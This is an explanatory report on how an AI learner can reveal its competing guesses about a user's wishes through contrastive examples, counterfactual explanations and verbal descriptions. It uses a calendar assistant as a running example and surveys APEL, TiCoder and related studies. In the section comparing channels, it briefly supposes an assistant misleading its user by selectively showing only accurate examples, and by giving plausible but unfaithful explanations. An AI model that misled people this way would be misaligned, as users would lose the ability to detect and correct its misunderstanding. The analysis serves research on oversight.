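# Contrastive Examples and Verbal Descriptions as Ways for an AI to Show Its Competing Hypotheses

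## When the evidence fits several hypotheses

People tell AI systems what they want by writing instructions, giving examples or correcting what the system does. The system infers a rule or goal from these and applies it to cases that nobody mentioned. Often more than one rule fits. A system that keeps track of the rival rules can ask the person to choose between them by showing a case where they give different results, explaining what would have changed one of its decisions, or describing a rule in ordinary language. These techniques come from program synthesis, robotics and explainable AI, which use different terms for them, but they are all meant to let a person see what the system has understood and misunderstood.

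In this report, a *hypothesis* is any rule, program or objective that fits everything the learner has seen so far. The *candidate set* contains the hypotheses the learner is still considering, often with a probability for each.

### Why several rules survive

Curve fitting is a mathematical example of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each further point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others. The remaining curves all match the recorded points, so they can differ only where no point has been recorded.

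Instructions can also fit several hypotheses. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) describe a user who says they enjoy reading tennis articles. The user may follow the professional circuit or want a better serve, and a few sample articles could still leave it unclear whether they want tennis satire.

The gap is especially visible in *programming by example*, where software builds a program from a few input-output pairs that the user supplies. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, describe a user, Alice, who supplies one edited photo in which her own face is clear and everyone else's is blurred. Programs that blur everyone except Alice, everyone who isn't smiling, or everyone without blonde hair would all fit the photo. Systems usually pick the shortest or simplest program, but *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided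 Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (2023) points out that the simplest program may not be the one the user meant.

Machine learning has a similar statistical problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when many distinct models reach the same performance on held-out data. Choosing among them on that performance alone is arbitrary. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, use "Rashomon set" for a collection of about equally accurate models and "predictive multiplicity" for their conflicting predictions on individual cases. They settle a conflict by checking which model does worse on labelled data held back from training. A system learning one person's wishes usually has no such labels, so it has to ask that person.

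### The scheduling assistant

Take an assistant that manages someone's calendar. It has seen its user decline four meetings. All four began after 5 pm, all four had more than eight people, and all four came from one department. The assistant is considering four rules:

- H1: the user declines late meetings (probability 0.4)
- H2: the user declines large meetings (0.3)
- H3: the user declines meetings from that department (0.2)
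- H4: the user declines only meetings that are both late and large (0.1)

This ranking comes from what the assistant assumed before it saw the four refusals, perhaps that people keep their evenings free and that rules with one condition are more common than rules with two. Bayes' rule reweights hypotheses only by how strongly each predicted the evidence. Every rule here predicts all four refusals with certainty, so the refusals leave the probabilities unchanged. More refusals of the same sort would not change them either.

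Time, size and department are *features*, measurable properties of a case that a rule may depend on. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of meeting.

| Start | Size | From that department? | Rules that decline | Probability of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Large | Yes | All four | 1.0 |
| Late | Large | No | H1, H2, H4 | 0.8 |
| Late | Small | Yes | H1, H3 | 0.6 |
| Late | Small | No | H1 | 0.4 |
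| Early | Large | Yes | H2, H3 | 0.5 |
| Early | Large | No | H2 | 0.3 |
| Early | Small | Yes | H3 | 0.2 |
| Early | Small | No | None | 0 |

All the evidence is in the top row. The rules also agree in the bottom row but disagree in the other six. An assistant that acted only on H1, its most probable hypothesis, would accept large morning meetings and decline small evening calls, even though it assigns a 60% chance to that rule being wrong.

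The same ambiguity arises when the learner is trying to infer an *objective*, which is whatever the system is trying to achieve. Engineers often write an objective as a reward function that scores behaviour by weighted features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the standard linear form for robots, which multiplies each feature of a situation by a weight and adds up the results. A calendar version might decline whenever a·late + b·large + c·department reaches 1, where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. H1 is then a = 1 with the other weights at zero, and H4 is a = b = ½ with c = 0. The four refusals establish only that a + b + c is at least 1, and infinitely many combinations of weights satisfy that.

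Giving the four rules probabilities that add up to 1 also assumes that one of them is right. The user might instead be declining anything that clashes with a child's bedtime, or anything that one particular manager chairs. John Stuart Mill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suspected that for any two conflicting hypotheses there were "probably a thousand more" that nobody was equipped to think of. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment refuting one of two theories of light does not prove the other, because light may be something else. Similarly, if the assistant eliminated H1, H2 and H3, it would still not have established H4.

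### One uncertainty, three channels

A *channel* is the form in which the learner shows its hypotheses to a person.

A *contrastive example* is a concrete case on which at least two hypotheses in the candidate set give different outputs. In program synthesis, it is called a "distinguishing input". The assistant might ask, "Should I decline a small 6 pm meeting from another department?" Only H1 declines that meeting. If the user says yes, only H1 remains. If the user says no, H1 is ruled out and the others keep their relative proportions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. A learner can rank possible questions by *information gain*, the expected drop in its uncertainty, in bits, once the person answers. The user can judge one meeting without having a theory of their own habits, but can't tell from the question which rules are at stake.

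A *counterfactual explanation* names a small change to an input that would have changed a system's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets out the standard form, which states the score the system gave, the values of certain variables that led to it, and the score the system would have given if those variables had other specified values, with everything else constant. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. Suppose the assistant, acting on H1, declines a fifth meeting just like the first four and explains, "I would have accepted it at 4 pm." This sentence describes the assistant's rule and may be wrong about what the user would have wanted. It would also be true under H4, because a 4 pm meeting is not both late and large, so the user still cannot tell which of the two rules the assistant followed.

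A *verbal description* is a statement or question in ordinary language about a rule, a feature or a class of cases. "I think you avoid late meetings; is that right?" covers all four late rows in the table, while the contrastive example covered one. But the wording is imprecise. A user who follows H4 could honestly say yes, because every meeting they have declined was late. "Late" might also mean after five to the assistant and after dinner to the user.

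Counterfactuals and contrastive examples are easily confused because both present a case slightly different from a familiar one. A counterfactual shows where a single model's output changes, whereas a contrastive example shows where several models disagree. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who would need £5,000 more income according to one model's counterfactual and £15,000 more according to an equally accurate model's. If income alone decides the outcome, the first model would approve the applicant after a £10,000 raise and the second would refuse. That raise is therefore a contrastive example, though it appears in neither counterfactual.

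Some work on counterfactuals considers several models at once but looks for cases where they agree. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) searches for one manageable change that would give a good outcome under every competing model, by making the outcome under the least favourable model as good as possible. Such a change would help an applicant, but asking a user about it would not help show which model is right, because all the models predict the same outcome.

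The two can also coincide. The 4 pm meeting in the assistant's explanation is early, large and from that department, and the table shows that the candidate set splits evenly on it. The assistant chose this meeting because it lies just across H1's boundary, so the even split happened by chance. The assistant also made a claim about the meeting when it could have asked about it.

Published terminology adds to the confusion. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses "contrastive explanation" to mean a minimal set of features that can change one classifier's prediction when their values are free to change and the rest stay fixed. For a late, large meeting under H4, time alone is such a set, and so is size alone. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses the phrase in a sense from philosophy, for an explanation of why one outcome occurred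 rather than another that someone expected, such as a refusal rather than an acceptance. Neither kind of explanation requires a second hypothesis, so neither is a contrastive example as defined above.

### Showing and answering

Whichever channel the learner uses to show its uncertainty, the person can reply by choosing an option, producing an output or writing freely. A user who is shown the 6 pm meeting could tap "decline", draft the message the assistant should send, or write "Decline, unless it's my own team." That last reply adds a condition that is in none of the four rules, and the user couldn't have expressed it by choosing between two buttons.

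Studies often change both how a question is presented and how the user answers it. Most of the earlier tools that Barnaby and colleagues set out to improve on show the user a concrete input and ask for the correct output. For example, the user might have to mark every face to blur in a crowded photo. Their own tool, Socrates, describes a class of inputs and offers a short list of behaviours. If a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record? Formally, a query is a condition φ on the input together with possible properties ψ₁ to ψₖ of the output, and each candidate program must satisfy exactly one of these properties whenever φ holds. If people do better with Socrates, the reason could be either that it describes inputs in words or that it lets users choose an answer instead of producing one.

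Li and colleagues come closer to varying only what the system shows while keeping the reply format fixed. Their language model shows the user a made-up example to label, a yes-or-no question or an open question, and in all three conditions the user may write as much as they like. The separation is imperfect because a yes-or-no question still invites a short answer. Merker and colleagues use a further variant from robotics, the preference query, in which the robot shows two possible movements and the person picks the better one, without either needing words.

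### Faithful and plausible explanations

What a learner shows, whether through examples or descriptions, may not match what drives its behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that people tend to conflate. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its audience and *faithful* if it correctly states what drives the system's output, whether or not it sounds convincing.

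Suppose the assistant is acting on H3. If it says "I declined because it was late", a user who dislikes late meetings will find the explanation sensible, even though it is false. The faithful explanation, "I declined because of the department", sounds strange, which would alert the user that something has gone wrong. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it, as a judge might rely on the stated reasons for a prediction of reoffending. They add that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need an explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) applies the same worry to language models that explain their own answers, arguing that such a model writes fluent reasons for an answer without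 access to the process that produced it.

A verbal description is harder to make faithful when the assistant holds several hypotheses. "I think you avoid late meetings" reports H1 accurately but omits the other hypotheses, which together have 60% of the probability. "Probably the hour, but it could be the size or the department" is closer to the assistant's actual state, but it gives the user more to take in.

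### Four questions for comparing the channels

A channel elicits correct answers if people's replies match what they want, both in the case they are shown and in every other case the learner will apply the reply to. Correctness matters much more than speed or confidence. If the user carelessly says no to the 6 pm meeting, an assistant that takes replies at face value will permanently rule out H1.

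*Simulatability* is how well people can predict a system's outputs after seeing an explanation. Researchers measure it by comparing how accurately people predict outputs on new inputs with and without the explanation. A good explanation would let the user predict what the assistant will do with a large morning meeting, including when it will make a mistake.

The channel succeeds if the user discovers that the assistant has misunderstood the objective before it acts on that error somewhere that matters. A user who answers every question correctly may still not notice that the assistant has settled on H3. The bedtime case is the hardest because the right rule was never in the candidate set, so the channel has to show the user that something is missing.

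The channel can mislead through outright lies or through selection. A person can catch lies if they can check what the channel shows against what the system does. Selection is harder to detect this way, because every example can be accurate. For instance, an assistant acting on H3 could show its user only small evening meetings from that department, which it declines, and large morning meetings from other departments, which it accepts. H1 gives the same answers in both cases, so the user would conclude that the assistant had learned to keep evenings free.

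## The case for showing examples on which the hypotheses disagree

People who cannot read a program can often say what it should do in a particular case. Programming by example and the argument for contrastive examples both rest on that fact. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking a school database for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate program lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns every name on both lists. Even an expert could miss the mistake. But suppose the database contains Alice Jones, who owns a dog, and Alice Smith, who owns a cat. The program returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither Alice has both pets.

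The person judging this case doesn't need to know SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A description in words would be harder for them to judge. "Names shared by the cat owners and the dog owners" accurately paraphrases the faulty program, and a hurried reader would probably accept it. Zhong and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect non-experts to recognise the right program from a paraphrase when the program's logic is complicated.

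### Distinguishing inputs

The learner generates hypotheses that fit everything it has seen, searches for an input on which they give different outputs, shows that input to a person, and uses the reply to update its set of hypotheses. It repeats these steps until the remaining hypotheses agree on every input it can find.

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) used this cycle in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* to write short programs that manipulate binary numbers and to work out what deliberately obscured code does. They used an SMT solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Once the learner has one program that fits the examples, it looks for a second program that also fits them and a *distinguishing input*, on which the two programs give different outputs. An *oracle* then supplies the correct output for that input. The oracle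 is typically another piece of software, but *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that it is sometimes a human user.

*Synthesis From Examples* (Gulwani, 2016) works through a case with a user in that role. The user wants a program that turns off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a binary number, and starts with one example, in which 01011 becomes 01000. Two programs that fit are (x + 1) & (x − 1) and (x + 1) & x, where "&" keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one. The learner asks about 00000, for which the first program returns 00001 and the second returns 00000. The user answers 00000, which rules out the first program. The fourth question, about 00110, rules out the second, which leaves that input unchanged when the user wants 00000. After six questions the learner can find only one program that fits, (((x − 1) | x) + 1) & x, where "|" keeps a 1 if either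 number has one. The user has given outputs for seven of the 32 possible five-digit inputs without reading any of these formulas.

In a flow chart of the method, Samanta's *Constraint-based Search, Part II* adds a validation step after the learner has established that no rival remains, in case the right program was never in the candidate set.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

When a learner has more than two hypotheses, some distinguishing inputs settle more than others. Information gain measures the difference. It starts from *entropy*, which is the learner's current uncertainty in bits:

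H(p) = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, and the sum runs over the candidate set. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The information gain from showing case x is the expected drop in entropy after the reply r:

IG(x) = H(p) − Σ P(r | x) · H(p after reply r)

The scheduling assistant gives its four rules probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so it starts with 1.85 bits of uncertainty. Suppose it asks about a large 10 am meeting from the department behind all four refusals. Under H2 (large meetings) and H3 (that department), the user would decline. Under H1 (late meetings) and H4 (meetings both late and large), the user would accept. Each answer therefore has a probability of 0.5. If the user declines, H2 and H3 remain with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits. If the user accepts, H1 and H4 remain with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which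 leaves 0.72 bits. On average, 0.85 bits remain, so the question yields 1 bit. Asking about the small 6 pm meeting from another department splits the probability 0.4 to 0.6 and yields 0.97 bits.

There is a quicker way to calculate these numbers. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that when each hypothesis determines the answer to a question, the information gain equals the learner's uncertainty about that answer. The learner should therefore ask the question whose answer it is least able to predict. Among yes-or-no questions, this is the one for which yes and no are closest to equally likely.

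### Allowing for wrong answers

All of this assumes that the user never makes mistakes. If the user gives the wrong reply 20% of the time, some of the unpredictability in each reply comes from mistakes and carries no information about the rule. A 20% chance of error has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the reply about the 10 am meeting gives only 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

| Meeting shown | Decline/accept split | Gain with no errors | Gain with 20% errors |
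|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 10 am, suspect department | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Small, 6 pm, other department | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Large, 10 am, other department | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Small, 10 am, suspect department | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Large, 6 pm, suspect department | 1.0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user's mistakes remove nearly three quarters of the information. They also shrink the gap between the first two meetings to about a hundredth of a bit, so the choice between them almost stops mattering. Making a question easier to answer can add much more information than making the split more even. If the user makes mistakes on only 10% of questions like the 6 pm one, that question yields 0.51 bits, nearly twice as much as the 10 am question with 20% errors.

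Errors also affect how the learner should use a reply. Instead of eliminating every hypothesis that conflicts with the reply, the learner can use Bayes' rule to reweight them all. With a 20% error rate, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis that matches the reply by 0.8 and that of every other hypothesis by 0.2, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the user follows H1 but mistakenly accepts the small 6 pm meeting on the first question. An assistant that eliminates hypotheses drops H1. It then asks about the large 10 am meeting from the suspect department, and the user correctly accepts, which rules out H2 and H3. Only H4 is left, so the assistant stops asking and accepts every small evening meeting from then on. After the same two replies, an assistant that reweights its hypotheses has H1 and H4 tied at 31% each, so it keeps asking. If the user then correctly declines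 a small 6 pm meeting from the suspect department, H1 rises to 52%.

This caution means the assistant has to ask more questions, because no single reply is decisive. The simple version of the update also treats the user's mistakes as independent of one another. If the user has misread the time zone, they may give the same wrong reply to every evening question, and the assistant will grow more confident in the wrong rule. Zhong and colleagues suggest a model in which a person's errors can depend on their earlier answers, but they did not build one.

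*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) studies a parallel case, in which AI systems choose programs by running tests. It proves that "soft" estimators have a strictly better signal-to-noise ratio than "hard" ones in that setting. The feedback comes from running code, so the proof does not carry over directly to people's answers.

### APEL

Zhong and colleagues combined these ideas in a system called APEL (Active Programming by Examples using a prior derived from a natural Language utterance). It was meant to let non-programmers produce correct SQL for requests in ordinary English, and the SQL could then serve as training data.

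APEL gets its candidates from Codex, a 2021 OpenAI language model for code. For each request, it runs 200 different prompts and takes 20 programs from each. It discards programs that won't run and groups those that return identical results on 1,000 random databases, although this doesn't prove that the programs in a group are equivalent. The 16 most common groups become the candidates, and more common groups get higher starting probabilities.

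APEL then needs a database on which the candidates disagree. It generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest information gain. It shrinks this database by repeatedly deleting a random 5% of the records, retrying up to 20 times whenever a deletion lowers the gain. After running this procedure three times, it uses the most informative database found with no more than 30 records, choosing the smaller one if there is a tie. Finally, it removes any tables and columns that no candidate mentions. The person sees the request, the small database and up to six possible results, plus "none of the above", and picks the result that the request calls for.

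In the human study, 11 university students who were not majoring in computer science and had never used SQL watched a 12-minute tutorial. They then worked on 240 requests from SPIDER, a standard collection of English requests that database experts paired with SQL programs. Each request was seen by 2.5 students on average, and each student answered about 1.8 questions on it. For APEL, Zhong and colleagues first assumed that a student would be right 70% of the time and would otherwise pick at random. They later estimated error rates for each student and each subject area from how often students agreed with one another and with Codex, without using the correct answers.

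APEL chose the correct program for 75% of the requests, the same as the original experts, compared with 59% for Codex's top choice. On requests classed as hard in SPIDER, APEL raised accuracy from 43% to 73%. The students' individual answers were right only 72% of the time, so a system that eliminated every program that conflicted with an answer would often have thrown out the correct one. No method of questioning could have scored above 88%, because for 12% of requests none of the 16 candidates was correct.

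The answer key could have favoured APEL in its tie with the experts, because two members of the research team produced it using APEL's own interface and changed 61 of the 240 expert programs in the process. However, they kept the original program wherever a request was ambiguous, and the corresponding author of the SPIDER paper endorsed the changes. Some of the experts' errors were also of a kind that a concrete example exposes. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert program returned a single name even when several people tied for youngest. The study had no group of students who read descriptions of the programs, so it shows that examples work for non-programmers but not that they work better than descriptions.

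Zhong and colleagues also tested APEL on a larger set of requests, with a simulated user who always picked the output of SPIDER's original program. APEL reached 91% accuracy, compared with 72% for Codex alone and a ceiling of 94%. It therefore closed 86% of the gap between Codex and the ceiling, compared with 55% in the human study. The two tests used different requests and answer keys, but human error probably explains much of the difference.

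### Informative cases can be too hard to judge

The most informative input may be too large for a person to read. The SPIDER sample databases that Zhong and colleagues tested in simulation averaged 33,295 records, while APEL's databases had about 10 records per request across all rounds of questions. The large databases gave more information per question, bringing accuracy to 86% after one question, compared with 81% for APEL's. APEL overtook them by asking up to three questions, each of which a person could realistically answer. The simulated user could read 33,000 records without tiring, so the comparison understates the advantage of small databases for real people.

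Small databases can be confusing in other ways. Random generation might put the United States in Asia, or produce two people with the same name and different ID numbers. A request for the highest value makes little sense if no record qualifies, and looks odd if only one does. APEL therefore copies individual values from the sample databases, sometimes with small changes, and tries to keep names unique where the original data does. It also adds artificial candidates, including one that always returns nothing, so that the search favours databases on which the real candidates return something meaningful. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these adjustments give up some information. APEL starts with all its stricter settings, including a limit of 15 records, and relaxes them only when it cannot find a database that distinguishes the candidates.

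Even so, some students found the work boring, and one question required adding 170,115 and 50,456. Counting records doesn't measure this effort. Zhong and colleagues propose estimating how hard each question is from the time people take to answer it, then choosing the questions that give the most value for the effort. This would address the objection more directly than a cap on records, but they left it for future work.

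### The best question is hard to compute

Another objection is that finding the best questions may take too long. Tiwari and colleagues proved that finding the plan that needs the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large problem of this type quickly. They showed that a fast method for planning questions would also solve set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

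Practical systems choose one question at a time by information gain. Even with four hypotheses, this greedy approach can miss the plan with the fewest questions on average. If the scheduling assistant starts with the 1-bit question about the 10 am meeting, it always needs two questions in total to identify the rule, assuming truthful answers. If it starts with the 0.97-bit question about the 6 pm meeting, it has a 40% chance of needing only that question, a 30% chance of needing two and a 30% chance of needing three. The second plan averages 1.9 questions, though its worst case is longer. Most users would never notice so small a difference in the average.

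The larger practical problem is that a single example may fit 10²⁰ programs in a typical data-transformation language, a figure mentioned by Tiwari and colleagues. Their learner samples from the highest-ranked programs and adds random ones for variety. It also groups inputs that look alike or produce similar-looking outputs, and uses only a few from each group.

They tested this on 791 text-editing tasks with a simulated user. In the baseline, the learner asked nothing, and the user had to find and correct the first wrong output. The baseline solved 184 tasks within four rounds. A version that grouped inputs by their outputs solved 717, and a typical round took under a second. That speed largely answers the objection for text editing, but it is little evidence about inputs as complicated as a whole database.

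Grouping can make the learner overlook the input that would have exposed an error. Across all the tasks, the version with grouping stopped with a wrong program 193 times and asked 276 questions that its current program already answered correctly. A version that considered almost every input stopped with a wrong program only 3 times but asked 5,082 such questions. Tiwari and colleagues generally treat stopping too early as the worse failure, since the user must then find the mistake alone. But they also warn that questions with seemingly obvious answers irritate people and make them trust the system less.

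### What has followed since Codex

Codex is outdated, and its 59% doesn't show how well a current model writes SQL. A better model would probably raise both the starting accuracy and the ceiling, leaving fewer errors for questions to fix. It still could not determine which of two sensible readings a particular person intended.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a similar approach for AI-written code. A system called TiCoder generates tests on which different versions of a program disagree, and the user marks each test "Yes", "No" or "Undef". For a function that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. Answering "No" shows that the user doesn't want repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of the AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it, and they reported a lower mental load when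 using it. Because the comparison was with having no such tool, the study doesn't separate the benefit of choosing distinguishing tests from the benefit of seeing any tests.

Choosing questions by information gain has also helped newer language models. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025), models wrote five possible test cases and asked about the most informative one. On 48 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, this led to more accurate programs than having the model write a single question directly, though stronger models gained less. Asking for the output on a new input could give more information than asking whether a proposed output was right, but it would take a person more effort. A reference program answered every question, and Kobalczyk and colleagues chose not to model human error, so the results don't show how well the method handles such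 error, which was the main problem in APEL's human study.

They also found a reason to be careful with a model's starting probabilities. In a game where one model had to guess another model's secret animal, choosing questions as though all the sampled animals were equally likely worked better than using the model's own probabilities. Similarly, an assistant that puts too much weight on H1 will choose questions that yield less information than it estimated.

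All of these methods need candidates that disagree, and language models don't always produce them. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites research by Richter and Papadakis in which models given the same vague request many times tended to stick to one reading. Mitsui's system instead starts by listing the questions a request leaves open, such as whether "the n-th term" counts from zero or one. For each question, a model writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point, and the system keeps an input only if the two programs give different results when run on it. The person then chooses between the two results, and the system saves the choice as a test for later code.

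On 40 tasks with one planted ambiguity each, two models found an input that separated the intended readings 92.5% of the time. They produced a usable record of the right decision for 85% and 90% of the tasks. Ordinary tests are a poor substitute, since no test distinguished the two readings in 42.7% of 600 AI-written test suites. Mitsui's work shows that useful cases are easier to construct than to find by chance. It leaves open whether people judge those cases correctly, because Mitsui evaluated the records and not how well people answer the questions.

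*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises information gain because it leaves out both the burden of asking and what the learner will do with the answer. Suppose the only pending invitation is to the small 6 pm meeting from another department, and a wrong decision carries a penalty of one unit. If the assistant asks nothing, it should accept, with a 40% chance of being wrong. The 1-bit question about the 10 am meeting would cut that risk to 10%. The 0.97-bit question about the 6 pm meeting would remove it, so the less informative question is more useful. If either question annoyed the user by more than 0.4 units, the assistant should accept without asking.

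In a household planning test with simulated users, their system satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Its questions were in words, but the same calculation could choose between contrastive examples. Zhong and colleagues had suggested a similar change to APEL.

Recent tools for turning English into SQL have mostly moved away from example databases. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) still assigns a probability to each candidate query. *AmbiSQL* (2025) offers drop-down menus of possible meanings for unclear phrases, and *ARCS* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and sliders. In *PleaSQLarify*, Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026) group queries by what they return and use information gain to choose which difference to ask about. In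 their study of 12 people, the tool helped users notice interpretations they had not anticipated. However, each choice removes every query that conflicts with it, so a careless click can eliminate the right query.

The move to menus, which Barnaby and colleagues also favour, may reflect the setting more than any failure of examples. APEL's students were paid to label data and could take time to study a small table, while someone querying a live database usually wants an answer straight away.

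## The case for counterfactual explanations

An AI uses contrastive examples to ask the user for a decision, whereas counterfactual explanations are about a decision the AI has already made. People who favour counterfactual explanations argue that we understand a decision best by learning what would have changed it.

### Why this rather than that?

The argument draws on research into how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concludes that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened rather than something else, usually something they expected. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the actual event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. For example, "Because she was hot" explains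 why Elizabeth opened a door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

A foil makes explaining easier. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes Lipton's rule, which is to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". Without a foil, the explanation would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and everything else that makes something a beetle. The foil also shows where the person's understanding has gone wrong. If a user asks why the assistant declined Thursday's 6 pm meeting but accepted Tuesday's, also at 6 pm, the assistant can leave the hour out of its answer and look for whatever differed between the two.

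Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts it and thinks older theories could handle contrasts anyway. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's objection that people who ask out of curiosity often want the whole causal story and have no foil in mind. A user checking an assistant before handing over their calendar may be curious in this way.

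Yes-or-no decisions raise a further difficulty. Lipton showed that explaining why something happened rather than *not* happening means listing all its causes. If the assistant can only accept or decline a meeting, explaining why it declined rather than accepted has the same problem. A specific comparison helps, and Lipton thought the two cases should have largely similar histories so that the differences stand out. A counterfactual explanation provides such a comparison by inventing a second meeting that is almost the same as the first.

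### Finding the nearest change

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the standard proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time. Such explanations don't require describing the inside of the model, which may have millions of parameters and which its owner may want to keep secret.

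To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the input x′ that is closest to the original input x and gives the desired output y′:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here f is the model and d is a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty, which makes the search easier:

minimise λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The suggested distance is the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a value and the median. An hour's shift then counts for less in a calendar where start times vary a lot.

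Suppose the scheduling assistant declines a 6 pm meeting of 12 people from the department involved in the earlier refusals. In this user's calendar, the MAD is two hours for start times and three people for meeting size. A department has no MAD, so assume that changing it to any other department counts as a distance of 1.5. The assistant treats 5 pm as early and a meeting of eight people as small.

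Under H1 (late meetings), let f be 1 for "decline" and 0 for "accept". Leaving the meeting alone costs λ, because the output is still wrong. Moving it to 5 pm costs 1/2 = 0.5. Once λ passes 0.5, the move is cheaper, and the explanation becomes "I would have accepted it at 5 pm." The same search gives a result for each rule:

| Rule the assistant might be using | Nearest accepted version | Distance | Other rules that accept it |
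|---|---|---|---|
| H1: late | Same meeting at 5 pm | 0.5 | H4 |
| H2: large | Same meeting with eight people | 1.33 | H4 |
| H3: department | Same meeting from another department | 1.5 | None |
| H4: late and large | Same meeting at 5 pm | 0.5 | H1 |

The choice of distance can greatly change the counterfactual, even when the network stays the same. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual for one strong student cut the previous grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible. With the MAD version, it left the grade average alone and cut the entrance exam score from 48 to 32.4.

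The search method depends on the model. For a neural network, a program can hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, using the same optimiser that trained the weights. That doesn't work for if-then rules like the assistant's, because a small change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged. For a decision tree, a program can follow the branches to the nearest approvals. For text, recent systems ask a language model to make the edits. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) check each edit against the model they are explaining and send failed edits back with feedback. On news articles, one of the language models they tested changed the predicted topic 16% of the time with a single attempt and 73% with repeated written feedback. The successful edits also differed more from the original article, so some of the gain came from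 making larger changes.

### Showing several counterfactuals side by side

If the AI tells a user only "I would have accepted it at 5 pm", the user can't know that the AI would still have declined under H2 and H3, which together have half the probability.

For each rule it is considering, the assistant could show the smallest change that would reverse its decision: "If you mind late meetings, I should accept this at 5 pm. If you mind big ones, I should accept it with eight people. If you mind the department, I should accept it from another one." The user then knows what the assistant is unsure about. A user who had never thought the department was relevant would also learn that the assistant is considering it. This is the best use of counterfactuals for showing competing hypotheses, and it requires a separate search for each hypothesis but no new mathematics.

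The altered meetings can also serve as contrastive examples. If the assistant asks whether the user would really accept them, the 5 pm version yields 1 bit of information, the eight-person version 0.97 and the other-department version 0.72. Their advantage is that they resemble an invitation the user has just read. The list would become unwieldy with many hypotheses, though. APEL, the SQL system described earlier, had up to 16 candidates for each request.

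Like Jabbari, researchers who study counterfactuals under competing models mostly want ones that hold whichever model is used. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that a counterfactual built for one model is quite likely to fail under another model of about equal accuracy. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) found that counterfactuals supported by real data survived a change of model better than those that altered as little as possible, but required larger changes. For the declined meeting, the change that satisfies all four rules is to move it to 5 pm, cut it to eight people and have another department send it. The size of this change is 3.33, compared with 0.5 for moving the meeting alone.

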